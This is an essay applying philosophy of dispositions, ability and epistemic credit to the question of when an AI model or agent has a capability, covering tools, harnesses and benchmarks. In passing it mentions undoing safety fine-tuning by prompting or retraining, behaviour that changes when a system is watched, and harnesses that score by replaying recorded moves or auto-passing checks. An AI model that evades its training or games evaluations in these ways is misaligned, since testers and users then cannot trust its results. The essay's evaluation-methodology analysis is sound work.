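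George Molnar defended the intrinsic view by redescribing the case. On his account, the key had only the disposition to open locks of a certain type. It keeps this disposition when the locksmith changes the lock, and "disposed to open the front door" was just another way of referring to it. Shoemaker himself held that the phrase doesn't name a genuine property.

The reply is that the key can have both powers, which are distinct because only one survives a change of lock. A person at a locked door with two keys wants to know which one has the power that depends on the lock. The only reason I know of for the defender to call that power spurious is the principle that dispositions are intrinsic, which is the point in dispute.

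Both sides agree about which doors a key will open. They disagree about whether the key gains and loses a power as the locks around it change, or permanently has the power to open doors with a certain kind of lock. The same choice comes up when a model can repair programs only with a command line. One can say that it gains a power when somebody connects the command line, or that it always had the power to repair programs *given a command line*. The second description becomes misleading if people leave out the condition "given a command line".

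### What a key and a lock have together

In *Perceiving Potentiality*, Vetter accepts both kinds of power. She calls them "potentialities", a term that covers everything from the fragility of a champagne glass to the faint possibility that a rock will break. A key has an intrinsic potentiality to open locks of a certain shape, and a door has an intrinsic potentiality to be opened by keys of a certain shape. Each could have its potentiality even if the other had never existed.

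When a key and a door both exist and the key fits, the pair has a *joint potentiality* for the key to open the door. Neither has this potentiality alone, but it is intrinsic to the pair because it depends on nothing else. The key also has an *extrinsic potentiality* to open this particular door, because the pair has the joint one. The door likewise has an extrinsic potentiality to be opened by the key. Molnar accepted joint potentialities but thought they made extrinsic ones unnecessary. His version needs fewer kinds of potentiality, but it treats the remark that a key opens the front door as a remark about the pair.

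Vetter also notes that some extrinsic potentialities depend on one particular partner and others on any partner of the right kind. The key's potentiality depends on that particular door. Bill Clinton's recognizability depends on a large enough group of people knowing his face, but it doesn't matter which group. If everybody forgot him, he would stop being recognizable without any change in himself. An AI model may likewise need some way of running commands, which dozens of harnesses provide, or it may work well only in the one harness its developer trained it in. The second case is a much bigger concern for a buyer with a different harness.

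When two things fail to produce an effect together, the failure may be due to only one of them. Saul Kripke imagined "killer yellow", a shade that instantly kills anyone who sees it, so nobody ever has a sensation of yellow from it. Lewis holds that the color can still be disposed to cause the sensation, and that the viewer's disposition to respond is finkish because seeing the color destroys it.

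### A suitable proportion of cases

Neither intrinsic nor joint potentialities explain why one glass is more fragile than another. A conditional is simply true or false, while fragility comes in degrees. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, proposed to count cases instead. A thing N is disposed to do M when C if and only if

$$\frac{C\text{-cases in which } N \text{ would do } M}{\text{all } C\text{-cases}} \text{ is a suitable proportion.}$$

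On Manley and Wasserman's account, a wine glass is more fragile than a tumbler because it would break in a greater proportion of falls. Each specific way for a disposition's trigger to occur, such as a fall from one meter onto a hard floor through ordinary air, is a *C-case*. Jaster's later account of ability is similar, but it counts situations in which an agent intends to do something.

They also wanted to deal with freak triggers. A sturdy concrete block might withstand enormous forces but have one weak spot, so that landing on a certain corner at exactly the right angle and force sets off a chain reaction that breaks it. Philosophers who try to save the conditional analysis by describing the trigger very precisely might happen to describe this fall, and they would then have to call the block fragile. Conversely, a crystal glass might survive just one peculiar kind of fall, and if they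 described that one, they would have to say the glass isn't fragile. If there were a thousand equally important kinds of fall, the block would break in one and the glass in 999, so the proportions give the right answer for both. Masks and mimics also have little effect on the proportions, because most falls involve neither foam nor a Hater of Styrofoam.

Chance makes it harder to say what a single case is. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, describes an object that has a 99 percent chance of breaking in every kind of fall. On the usual reading, the claim that it *would* break in a given kind of fall is true only if it breaks in all the closest possible worlds where that fall happens. For every kind of fall, it survives in some of those worlds, so no kind of fall counts toward its fragility, and an object that nearly always breaks is classed as not fragile at all.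 Vetter instead treats each case as a complete possible world, centered on the object at a particular time. The object either breaks or survives in each one, and it breaks in about 99 percent of them. The same problem can arise in testing language models, because a model's response is a random draw. A tester who credits only the tasks that a model never fails could give a very reliable model a score of zero.

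According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what counts as a suitable proportion depends partly on the trigger and partly on the context in which somebody ascribes the disposition. The range of cases is harder to settle. Some cases may deserve more weight than others, depending on the context and on how close they are to the actual world. There are also infinitely many possible falls, so the set that would break a wine glass may be the same size as the set that would break a tumbler, in which case counting can't distinguish them. Ordinary speakers easily compare the two glasses, and it is hard to believe that they have a measure over infinite sets in mind.

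Context doesn't give speakers complete freedom to choose the range, however. A shipping company that handles glasses only in foam still prints "fragile" on the box, because the foam might slip or somebody might already have unpacked the glasses. They would not count as fragile if the company restricted the range to falls in foam.

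## When a machine learning model has a capability

A tester who asks whether a model can add has to choose the sums, the wording of the questions and the answers that count as right, just as someone who calls a glass fragile has a range of falls in mind. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that the resulting score is an inference, not a direct measurement. Anyone who treats it as evidence of a capability relies on some theory of what being capable means, which evaluators often leave unstated.

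Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a detailed account of capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They analyze sentences of the form "M is able to do X", where M is a model and X is something it might do in general, such as adding two-digit numbers, rather than on one occasion. They borrow from theories of human ability but take no side on whether models are agents in the philosophical sense.

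Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who looks at vases and says which come from the Ming dynasty and which are forgeries. Each vase a tester hands him is a *query*, and he succeeds on it if his verdict is correct. The background conditions include the light in the room, how much time he gets and whether he may pick up the vase and feel the glaze. For a language model, a query might be the pair of numbers 23 and 34. The tester has to turn the pair into text, perhaps "What is 23 + 34?" They count the rule for doing this, the *prompting strategy*, as one of the background conditions.

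### Luck, bad light and memorized vases

If the tester hands Kevin a single forgery and he calls it a forgery, he may have guessed. A theory of capability therefore has to include *reliability*, meaning success across a range of queries. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of writing anything a good model writes, yet it is capable of very little. The success rate that matters varies with the task. For example, a single instance of hate speech may be enough to worry a developer.

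Kevin can also fail for reasons that have little to do with his skill, for instance because he is distracted or the room is dark. Cognitive scientists distinguish his *competence*, which stays the same in these situations, from his *performance*, which varies. A language model's performance also depends heavily on background conditions. Models often do better if the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. Even splitting the text into tokens in an unusual way has significantly raised scores on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles. Harding and Sharadin think such changes affect how well a tester elicits a capability, not the capability itself.

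These two requirements suggest what they call the *orthodox analysis*:

*A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X.*

They think most people in machine learning work with something like this, and it is related to Lewis's and Kratzer's accounts of "can". It gives the right answer about Kevin in the dark, since he would succeed in better light.

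They reject it because of a third requirement, *non-coincidence*. Kevin could reliably get every vase right and still be unable to detect forgeries. He might have memorized the labels of these particular vases, or he might be separating the battered vases from the well-preserved ones in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries.

The language model BERT did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, but McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that much of its success came from simple tricks, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which these tricks give the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped. OpenAI's GPT-4 had largely memorized a dataset that researchers were using to test its causal reasoning.

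Memorization doesn't always rule out a capability. If Kevin had memorized every Ming vase, Harding and Sharadin would say that he can detect forgeries, though by an odd method. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, say that a model with a giant table of memorized sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't work out a sum that wasn't in the table. The two verdicts are compatible because Ming vases, unlike sums, are finite in number.

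### Adding an attempt

Harding and Sharadin repair the orthodox analysis with an ingredient from the conditional analysis of human ability, on which a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. In slightly simplified words, their version is:

*A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, reliably across queries, if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X, then the model succeeds at X.*

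As shorthand, they say that the model "tries" to do X when this explanation is the best one, but the account does not depend on whether this really counts as trying.

To find out what an output is directed at, they propose changing the input. An output is directed at X if it meets two conditions:

1. The model gives a different output when the tester changes the input in a way that is relevant to X.
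2. The model gives the same output when the tester changes the input in a way that is irrelevant to X.

Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" Changing 23 to 24 is relevant to addition, so the answer should change. Rewording the question to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" is irrelevant, so the answer should stay the same. Now suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is. The model's answer is still correct, but it won't change when the tester changes 23 to 24, so the model fails the first condition. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may answer 57 by chance. It will then probably fail the second condition, because its answer is likely to change when the tester replaces the plus sign with "plus".

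For the first condition, Harding and Sharadin describe relevant changes as changes to the query, but replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes the query and not the sum, so a model that adds perfectly will still answer "57". A relevant change should alter the right answer. A model can still pass the test with wrong answers. If it answers "56" to 23 + 34 and "57" to 24 + 34, it may well be trying to add and failing.

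Harding and Sharadin offer the test as one way of applying their definition, and they acknowledge its limits. It can't distinguish between two capabilities that produce the same behavior in all conditions. Understanding language and being sensitive to which words occur together might be such a pair. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the tester has almost nothing to use for the second condition. And because behavior alone never fully establishes which explanation is best, a tester may have to examine the computation inside the model.

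### Discarding what was not an attempt

The protocol built on this test starts out like an ordinary evaluation. The tester generates many queries, chooses several sets of background conditions and collects the model's outputs under each set. Then the tester checks every output with a test of directedness fixed in advance, throws away the outputs that weren't attempts at X, and calculates a success rate from the rest:

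$$\frac{\text{queries on which the model tries to do } X \text{ and succeeds}}{\text{queries on which the model tries to do } X}$$

On this account, a model can do X if it succeeds in a high enough share of its attempts under at least one set of conditions. This measure is close to Jaster's fraction for human ability, with directedness in place of intention. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests and gets 38 of the other 40 right. It succeeds on 38 percent of the requests but on 95 percent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on a high success rate on attempts when the model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

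They also say that the model can't do X if no set of conditions gives reliable success. That follows from the definition, but a tester can try only some of the possible conditions.

Separating attempts from successes helps explain what some kinds of training do. Developers often fine-tune a model on people's preferences between its outputs, which makes it produce hate speech in far fewer situations, but a clever prompt or a little more fine-tuning can undo the effect. Harding and Sharadin conclude that this training mostly changes how often the model tries, and that its success rate when it tries stays about the same. Solved examples in a prompt can likewise get a model to attempt the right task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

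Other researchers call the tendency to try a *propensity*. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat capabilities and propensities as two kinds of disposition. A system's capabilities show in how its behavior varies with the difficulty of a task, and its propensities show in how its behavior varies with incentives, such as signs that somebody is watching. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticizes existing tests of propensities for often confusing them with capabilities.

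Training that works perfectly poses a problem for the account. If no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech, most people would say the training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, just as Lehrer could have picked up a red candy if he had chosen to. Harding and Sharadin mean so little by "trying" that they aren't sure this conditional is definitely true or false. If it is true, they can adopt Mandelkern and colleagues' revision, which requires some practically available action that would lead to success. They suggest that an action is available to a text model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it.

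### Where the model ends

At the core of a language model is a function that takes a list of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next:

$$p_\theta : (x_1, \ldots, x_n) \mapsto \mathbf{z} \in \mathbb{R}^{|V|}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $V$ for the vocabulary and $\mathbf{z}$ for the list of scores. Other software splits the user's text into tokens beforehand and picks the next token from the scores afterward. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with $p_\theta$ alone. They count everything else as background conditions, including the software that splits the text, even though the model was trained with one particular version of it. Carro and colleagues took their division between a system's identity and its operational context from this scheme.

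Harding and Sharadin admit that the boundary is largely a convention, and they give a rule for drawing it. If testers hold some feature of the scaffolding fixed across all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to count that feature as part of the model. They add that very complex scaffolding, such as software that chains many calls to a language model, seems to change the architecture and create a new model. They present this as a consequence of the rule, but the rule depends on whether scaffolding stays constant, and complex scaffolding can change between tests more often than a one-line instruction does.

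*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) draws the boundary much more widely, assigning every reported result to a system $S = (M, H, E, U)$ made up of the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority to the system. A tester who follows this scheme never has to decide whether a tool is part of the model, but can't say what the model would do in another harness without testing a different $S$.

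Harding and Sharadin apply their own boundary to a perfect content filter, which blocks every output that would amount to some harmful act. The model and filter together can't perform the act. The model still has the general ability, which the filter masks, but it lacks what they call a *deployment-specific* ability, one relative to the conditions in which people will use it. Perfect training is different because it changes $p_\theta$ itself, whereas a filter can be removed.

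This answer is hard to reconcile with the rule about fixed features. If an outside researcher can reach a commercial model only through its website, the filter is active in every test. By the rule, the filter is then part of the researcher's "model", which lacks the harmful ability. The developer can switch the filter off, so the developer's "model" has the ability. The two could contradict each other while using the same product name, and neither would be mistaken.

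### Separate conditions for each model

Kevin's rival, Elyna, may also be able to spot forgeries, but only while humming show tunes. Testing them both in silence would be unfair to her. Harding and Sharadin think identical prompts can be unfair to models in the same way, because models with different training can be hindered by different things. They criticize HELM, a large project for comparing language models, for using the same prompts with every model to avoid "model-specific incantations". They argue that testers should use the incantations if they work, and compare each model under the conditions in which it does best.

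Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a study by Lakretz and colleagues, in which people beat language models at grammar in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

A tester who chooses conditions separately can rig them, for example by putting the answer in the prompt so that the model only has to repeat it. Harding and Sharadin reply that repeating an answer isn't an attempt at the task, so their definition excludes such conditions.

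### A maze and a path-finder

A tool that works out the answer is harder to exclude than a prompt that contains it. Harding and Sharadin don't discuss this invented example. A model has to find a route through a maze, which a harness presents as a grid of characters with an E at the exit. Only the exit's position changes from maze to maze. The harness also provides a path-finding program and submits whatever route the program returns.

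In one version, the program opens the maze file itself, and the model only has to write `solve()`. It writes this every time, and every route is correct. The orthodox analysis seems to imply that the model can solve mazes, since it reliably gets them solved under some conditions. The behavioral test gives a better answer. When the tester moves the exit, the correct route changes but the model still writes `solve()`, so the output doesn't count as an attempt and the protocol discards it.

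In another version, the model must find the E in the grid and give the program the exit's location by writing something like `solve(exit=(7,2))`. Its output now changes when the exit moves and stays the same when the tester rewords the request. The model only reads a position off the grid, and the program does the searching. But the model passes the test and the routes are correct, so by Harding and Sharadin's definition it can solve mazes.

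Requiring an attempt excludes outputs unconnected to the task, but it doesn't limit how much of the task the background conditions can do. The definition requires only *some* conditions, which can include any tool. If a harness forwards a model's messages to a professional mathematician and submits the replies, then under this definition the model can prove theorems as long as it can pass on a question accurately.

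A defender might answer that the model was trying only to locate the exit. The tester could check this by varying the walls as well, but only if the program doesn't need the whole grid as its input. In that case, blocking a corridor would change the right route but not the model's call, and the model would fail. If the program does need the whole grid, the call changes with every wall and the model passes again, although copying out a grid is no closer to solving a maze than finding an E. Looking for the purpose behind the call doesn't help either, because somebody who types an address into a navigation app is trying to get there even if the app plans the whole route.

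The result also depends on which output the tester examines. If the harness sends the route back to the model and the model copies it into a final answer, that answer changes with the maze even in the `solve()` version. The tester could expose the copying by making the program return a wrong route. However, Harding and Sharadin allow only changes that the model could encounter in deployment, and it would never encounter a wrong route there if the program makes no mistakes. They leave the right test for systems with language models as components to future work.

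Under the rule about boundaries, whether the bare network $p_\theta$ can solve mazes depends, oddly, on how people test it. If every evaluation includes the path-finder, the path-finder is part of a new, larger model, and only that model counts as able to solve mazes. If testers sometimes remove the path-finder, it is a background condition, and $p_\theta$ alone counts as able to solve mazes, even though the path-finder is the program that solves them.

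The natural remedy is to restrict the conditions. Harding and Sharadin already do this for deployment-specific abilities, where the tester says which conditions are fixed and which may vary. For example, Kevin has no general ability to detect forgeries, but an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has seen before can usefully employ him. In the maze case, restricting the conditions gives two separate claims, one about solving mazes with a path-finder and one about solving them without it.

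Millière and Rathkopf's work suggests a way to decide which tools a more general claim may include. They discuss puzzles that ask a model to continue a pattern of letters in a scrambled alphabet. Models did badly, and one explanation is that the puzzles require counting, which the models couldn't do reliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If the test is about analogies, counting is an *auxiliary* demand, so supplying the interpreter makes the test fairer. By the same reasoning, a path-finder would be acceptable in a test of writing clear walking directions, but not in a test of finding the way. This works only if the tester can say in advance which parts of a task belong to the capability, which will be hard for a broad capability such as software engineering.

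Voudouris and colleagues would first ask what the tester is measuring. They hold that no single choice of what to test is correct for every purpose, and that a model with tools has different capabilities from the same model alone. They compare a model inside a protective system to a fragile glass inside a box, and warn against measuring the glass alone when the pair matters. They think every evaluation should focus on the system people use, but a safety evaluation may also need to examine the bare model more thoroughly, since a hard enough shake can break a glass in its box. They also replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system has a capability with a curve, $p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$, the probability of a behavior $v$ given measurable features $\pi$ of the situation and properties $\theta$ of the system. The tester has to choose the features before seeing how the system performs.

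For mazes, the features might be the number of dead ends and the size of the grid. Without the path-finder, a model's success rate might fall steadily as the number of dead ends grows. If the model has the path-finder, dead ends might make no difference, and its success rate might fall only when the grid is so large that it misreads the position of the E.

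## Whether success belongs to the system, its tools or its builders

A model with a path-finder may get every route right, however many dead ends the maze has, and people may still hesitate to say that the model solves mazes. They expect the next route to be correct, but they want to know whose success it is, which a success rate doesn't show.

Philosophers who study knowledge have asked the same question about true beliefs. Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes a man called Temp who checks a room's temperature with a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, and its reading fluctuates at random within a range. But someone hidden in the room controls the thermostat and makes the temperature match the reading whenever Temp looks. Temp is right every time and has no reason to suspect anything.

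Pritchard holds that Temp still doesn't know the temperature. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Temp's beliefs about the temperature are always true, and they could not easily have been false.
2. They are true because the helper adjusts the room, and no ability of Temp's explains their truth.
3. A person knows something only if the person's own abilities deserve a significant share of the credit for getting it right.
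4. So Temp doesn't know the temperature, and reliability isn't enough for knowledge.

The first premise implies that luck isn't what keeps Temp from knowing, since the helper guarantees that his beliefs are true. Pritchard instead objects to the *direction of fit*. Beliefs ought to follow the facts, but here the helper changes the facts to match Temp's beliefs. Someone who thinks knowledge is simply reliable true belief can reject the third premise and say that Temp knows, but few people will want to.

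"Credit" in this argument is about what explains a success, not about praise. If a safe opened because of a burglar's skill, the success is creditable to him, even though he deserves no praise for it.

Someone can also deserve credit for a success without being reliable. In one thought experiment, Barney looks at a real barn in a district where most of what look like barns are only façades. His good eyesight explains why he is right, but he could easily have looked at a façade and been wrong. Measuring how often a system succeeds therefore doesn't show what explains its successes.

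### An environment altered in advance

Temp's helper intervenes every time Temp looks. The people who adapt an AI system's surroundings usually finish before it starts work, so it isn't obvious that an agent in a well-prepared environment is in Temp's position.

Suppose an engineer tidies up a code repository and adds a clear description of each file, and an agent then repairs a fault in it. The engineer made the right repair easier to find, but a wrong repair would still have been wrong. Temp's helper, by contrast, made any answer right. John Greco compares the engineer's kind of help to a brilliant pass in soccer, which can leave a teammate with a very easy goal, though the teammate still scores it.

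However, timing doesn't separate the two cases. Suppose Temp's thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, and engineers set his building's heating to 20 degrees years ago. Nobody is reacting to Temp now, but his success has as little to do with reading a thermometer as before. Software can have the same defect. Some testing tools save a program's current output and treat it as correct from then on. If a harness saved a new copy after every edit, every repair would pass, including one that broke the program, even if the person who configured the harness had left the company long ago.

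A better guide is a variant of Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts, in which the tester changes the facts but leaves the support in place. If the tester puts a different fault in the tidy repository, a capable agent will write a different repair. If the heating fails and the room cools to 12 degrees, the stuck thermometer will still show 20. Floridi's dishwasher does well by this standard because its spray removes the food. The box holds the water in but doesn't make dirty plates count as clean.

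Even if the argument is right, a visitor who wants to know how warm the room is can safely ask Temp, as long as the helper is always there. The argument shows that Temp's success doesn't come from his ability, which matters to somebody thinking of hiring him to read thermometers elsewhere.

### Shares of the credit

The facts can also reach the output through a tool, as when a pathfinding program reads the maze for a model, and then the model deserves only part of the credit.

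Pritchard discusses a traveler, Jenny, who gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. The person knows the area, and Jenny believes what she hears. Most of the credit for her true belief belongs to her informant, but some belongs to her, since she would not have asked someone obviously mad or followed plainly false directions. Her success is creditable to her to a *significant degree*, which Pritchard thinks is enough for knowledge, though a stricter theory would require it to be *primarily* creditable to her.

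A model that passes a sum to a calculator may be in much the same position. It deserves some of the credit if it worked out which sum to do, and more if it would notice that a patient's dose had come out a thousand times too high. A model that writes the same call to a path-finder whatever the maze looks like deserves almost none. Nobody has said how large a share must be to count as significant, so the theory is more useful for comparing cases than for setting a threshold.

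The builders of a tool may also have a claim to credit. Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* discusses an example by the philosopher Krist Vaesen about Sissi, who inspects luggage at an airport. The work is so dull that inspectors stop paying attention, so the airport installs new scanners that occasionally show a false image of something suspicious. The inspector can click on the image to reveal that it is false. These images keep Sissi alert, and one day she sees a real gun that she would probably have missed with the old scanner. Vaesen says that Sissi knows there is a gun in the bag, but that the credit belongs to the new technology or to whoever decided to install it.

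I think this gives the scanner too much credit. Sissi would have missed the gun without it, but that doesn't mean the scanner spotted the gun. A cup of coffee might have kept her just as alert, and we wouldn't say the coffee spotted it. In Ernest Sosa's terms, the false images improved her shape, while her trained eye, the seat of her competence, recognized the weapon. Whoever installed the scanner deserves separate credit, because the airport now catches more guns.

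The same distinction applies to experiments that remove one part of an agent and measure how far the score falls. A large fall shows that the agent needed the part, but not that the part did most of the task, since removing the power supply would also bring the score to zero.

### When a tool counts as part of the system

Some philosophers would object to dividing credit between a thinker and a tool. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a tool can be part of the thinker.

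One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, using the screen to do something they could have done in their heads. Clark and Chalmers propose what philosophers now call the *parity principle*, which holds that a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it functions as a process that people would count as thinking if it happened in the head.

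Clark and Chalmers's best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same role in his life that biological memory plays in Inga's.

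This doesn't make every reference book part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook has four features that support the conclusion:

1. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when its contents would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

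Clark and Chalmers have doubts about the fourth condition, past endorsement, since people may acquire some beliefs without it. They are more certain that constancy matters, and would be much less likely to say Otto already believed the address if he had looked it up in a guidebook he used once.

A bookkeeping agent might have two resources. One is a file of notes that the agent writes about each client and that its harness loads at the start of every task. The other is a tax database that a client lets it use for a week. The notes have all four features if the agent acts on them without rechecking them. The database has the second at most. By these conditions, the notes are part of the system that remembers the clients' affairs, and the database is a guidebook. If the client later makes the access permanent and the agent starts using the database for everything, the database gradually becomes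 part of that system too. Clark and Chalmers accept that some intermediate cases will have no definite answer.

The third condition seems odd when applied to software, since it means that a tool belongs more fully to a system that uses it less carefully. An agent that automatically endorses its notes is easy to sabotage, because anybody who can write to the file can change what the agent does. A cautious developer would have the agent check its notes against the accounts, but by this condition, checking the notes makes them less a part of the agent's memory.

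*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because "it was coupled to the mathematician". They accuse Andy Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is inferring that something is part of a thinker because it is closely connected to one. The nerves that lead to a muscle are coupled to it and make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle. If constant use and trust were enough, a rock that somebody always carried and relied on would be part of that person's memory.

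According to Adams and Aizawa, whether something thinks depends on what goes on inside it. They propose that thinking involves representations whose meaning does not come from social convention. Words in a notebook get their meaning from convention, so a process that consists only of such words isn't thinking. They also cite evidence that brains process information by different principles from DVD players, cell phones and other devices. They say new evidence could overturn this conclusion.

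According to the objection, the bookkeeping agent's notes and database are both connected to the model, but neither is part of it, however long the connection lasts. This is plainly right about the *model*, since its parameters stay the same when somebody deletes the notes.

Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote about the pencil) and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument for the extended mind commits the fallacy. One way to defend their verdict is that the argument starts from the role of Otto's notebook, which is to store addresses and guide his actions as Inga's memory guides hers. Otto's close connection to the notebook matters because the notebook couldn't have that role without it. A rock in his pocket stores no addresses, so it doesn't have the role however often he touches it. But Adams and Maher add a demanding condition of their own, that the system as a whole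 must take responsibility for what it means.

This reply answers the charge of fallacy, but it leaves open whether having the right role is enough, and Adams and Aizawa would say it isn't. People testing AI systems can mostly ignore that dispute, because a file of notes can be part of an agent whether or not anything in the agent thinks, just as a chain is part of a bicycle although it can't go anywhere by itself. The notes the harness supplies belong to the agent, not to the model. The borrowed database belongs to neither, so a claim about what the agent can do has to mention it.

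### Why belonging doesn't settle credit

A system doesn't earn credit for a success just because the cause is inside it. Pritchard uses Alvin Plantinga's example of a man whose brain lesion makes him believe he has a brain lesion. A belief formed this way is always true, and its cause is inside his head, but he is right in spite of his cognitive abilities, not because of them. Pritchard says a disposition to form beliefs counts as an ability only if it is reliable and suitably integrated with the person's other such dispositions.

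Wheeler gives a similar account of when users deserve credit for what a resource helps them do, using the example of Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman with a terrible memory. Sabinus bought slaves, had each learn poetry by heart, and placed them at the end of his couch at dinner parties to prompt him. He believed that he knew whatever they knew. Wheeler agrees with Sabinus that credit depends on ownership, but not the kind that comes from buying something. For a resource's successes to count as the user's own, the resource must be functionally integrated with the rest of the user's cognitive system.

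A company with a permanent license for a search tool owns it in Sabinus's sense. A tester can check whether the company's agent has integrated the tool by making the tool return an answer that conflicts with the agent's other information, or by making it fail halfway through a task. An agent that notices the conflict and looks for another source has integrated the tool, while one that copies whatever comes back is closer to Sabinus repeating verses that others fed him.

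### What the developers contributed

Even a fully integrated system may owe its success to the people who built it. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task depends on what a system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how well it learns. Developers can raise the first two almost without limit, by writing their own knowledge into the system or by giving it enormous amounts of training data. They can therefore produce nearly any level of skill at a chosen task without improving the system's ability to learn. When programmers study chess for years and write what they find out into a chess program, its victories are evidence of the programmers' intelligence. Chollet proposed measuring a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience.

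A test of whether success belongs to the system or its developer needs tasks that are new to both. Suppose a developer studies 100 kinds of puzzle and writes a strategy for each into a harness. A tester then runs the system on a puzzle of the 73rd kind. The puzzle is new to the system, but the developer has prepared for it. Chollet calls the ability to deal with situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered *developer-aware generalization*. By that standard, success on the 73rd kind of puzzle counts for little compared with success on a kind the developer never thought of.

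*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes an extreme case, a harness that scores 100 percent on all the public games of the foundation's latest benchmark by replaying the moves of human players. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, excludes harnesses from its official scores for reasons like this. It compares the systems it wants to measure to a person who walks into the testing center without having heard of the games.

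The argument applies to training as well as to harnesses. A developer could generate millions of puzzles that resemble the benchmark, train a model on them and submit the model without a harness. The preparation would then be in the parameters, but the score would still come from the developer's preparation. The *ARC-AGI-3* report treats both kinds of preparation as overfitting. Useful help can also move from outside the model into it. Researchers first applied step-by-step reasoning to models from outside, and OpenAI later built it into the model o1. It improved performance in many fields, whereas a list of recorded moves is useless in a game with different rules.

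Chollet doesn't require a system to start from nothing, which would be impossible. Students have teachers, and every language model learned from text that millions of people wrote. The benchmark is meant to compare systems that started with similar help, so its puzzles rely on a few things people know from early childhood, such as that objects persist and can collide, and avoid language and cultural symbols. This works for small puzzles, but it would be very hard to list everything that a programmer and a language model each knew before working on the same software.

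The argument is also about intelligence, which many capability claims don't mention. The chess program plays chess well, and should continue to, whoever thought of its strategies, though its developers' work is a reason to doubt that it could learn another game.

### The user's point of view

The question of credit may seem pointless to somebody who only needs the work done, and an example from Pritchard supports this attitude. A man wrongly believes that he is clairvoyant. His powerful wife wants him to keep his illusion and can fix the result of any horse race. Anybody who knows about the arrangement can safely bet on the horse he names, although he has no ability to predict races. A *reliable informant* may be someone with a reliable ability or someone whose information will not lead people astray, and the bettor needs only the second.

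The *ARC-AGI-3* report similarly concedes that better harnesses will let people automate more tasks, which has economic value even if it isn't progress toward general intelligence.

But the bettor does need to know about the tipster's wife. If she leaves him, his tips become worthless, while a person who could judge horses would go on being right. A user can therefore ignore the source of a success only while the support stays in place and the task stays the same. A firm that buys an agent for its own repositories and controls the harness may be in that position for years. If it plans to move the agent to another department, it needs to know which successes depended on the first department's files.

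### Barriers and parts of the task

People regularly have to settle the question of credit in exams. Wheeler retells Ken Aizawa's story about Otis, who skips all his organic chemistry classes, copies the textbook onto small cards, smuggles them into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor threatens to fail him, Otis cites the theory of the extended mind and says the cards are part of his memory. The tutor answers that Otis's performance did not involve the abilities that "were the whole point of the test."

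Wheeler thinks that Otis hasn't used the cards for long enough, and that he might win an appeal if they had become a regular part of his life. The tutor's answer is better than this suggests, because it depends on what the exam is meant to test, not on how long Otis has had the cards. What the exam is meant to test is also easier to decide than where Otis's mind ends. If it is meant to show what students can do without notes, Otis can't use the cards even if he has carried them for ten years, whereas in an open-book exam he could use cards he wrote that morning.

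Educational testers have made this idea a working rule for deciding what help to allow students with disabilities. The ability a test is meant to measure is called its *construct*. An *accommodation* removes a barrier unrelated to the construct. Large print in a history exam is an accommodation because knowing history doesn't depend on eyesight. A *modification* changes what the test measures, usually by doing part of the task for the student. If a teacher reads the passages aloud in a reading test, the student no longer has to decode the printed words. Reading the questions aloud in a mathematics test, however, may be an accommodation.

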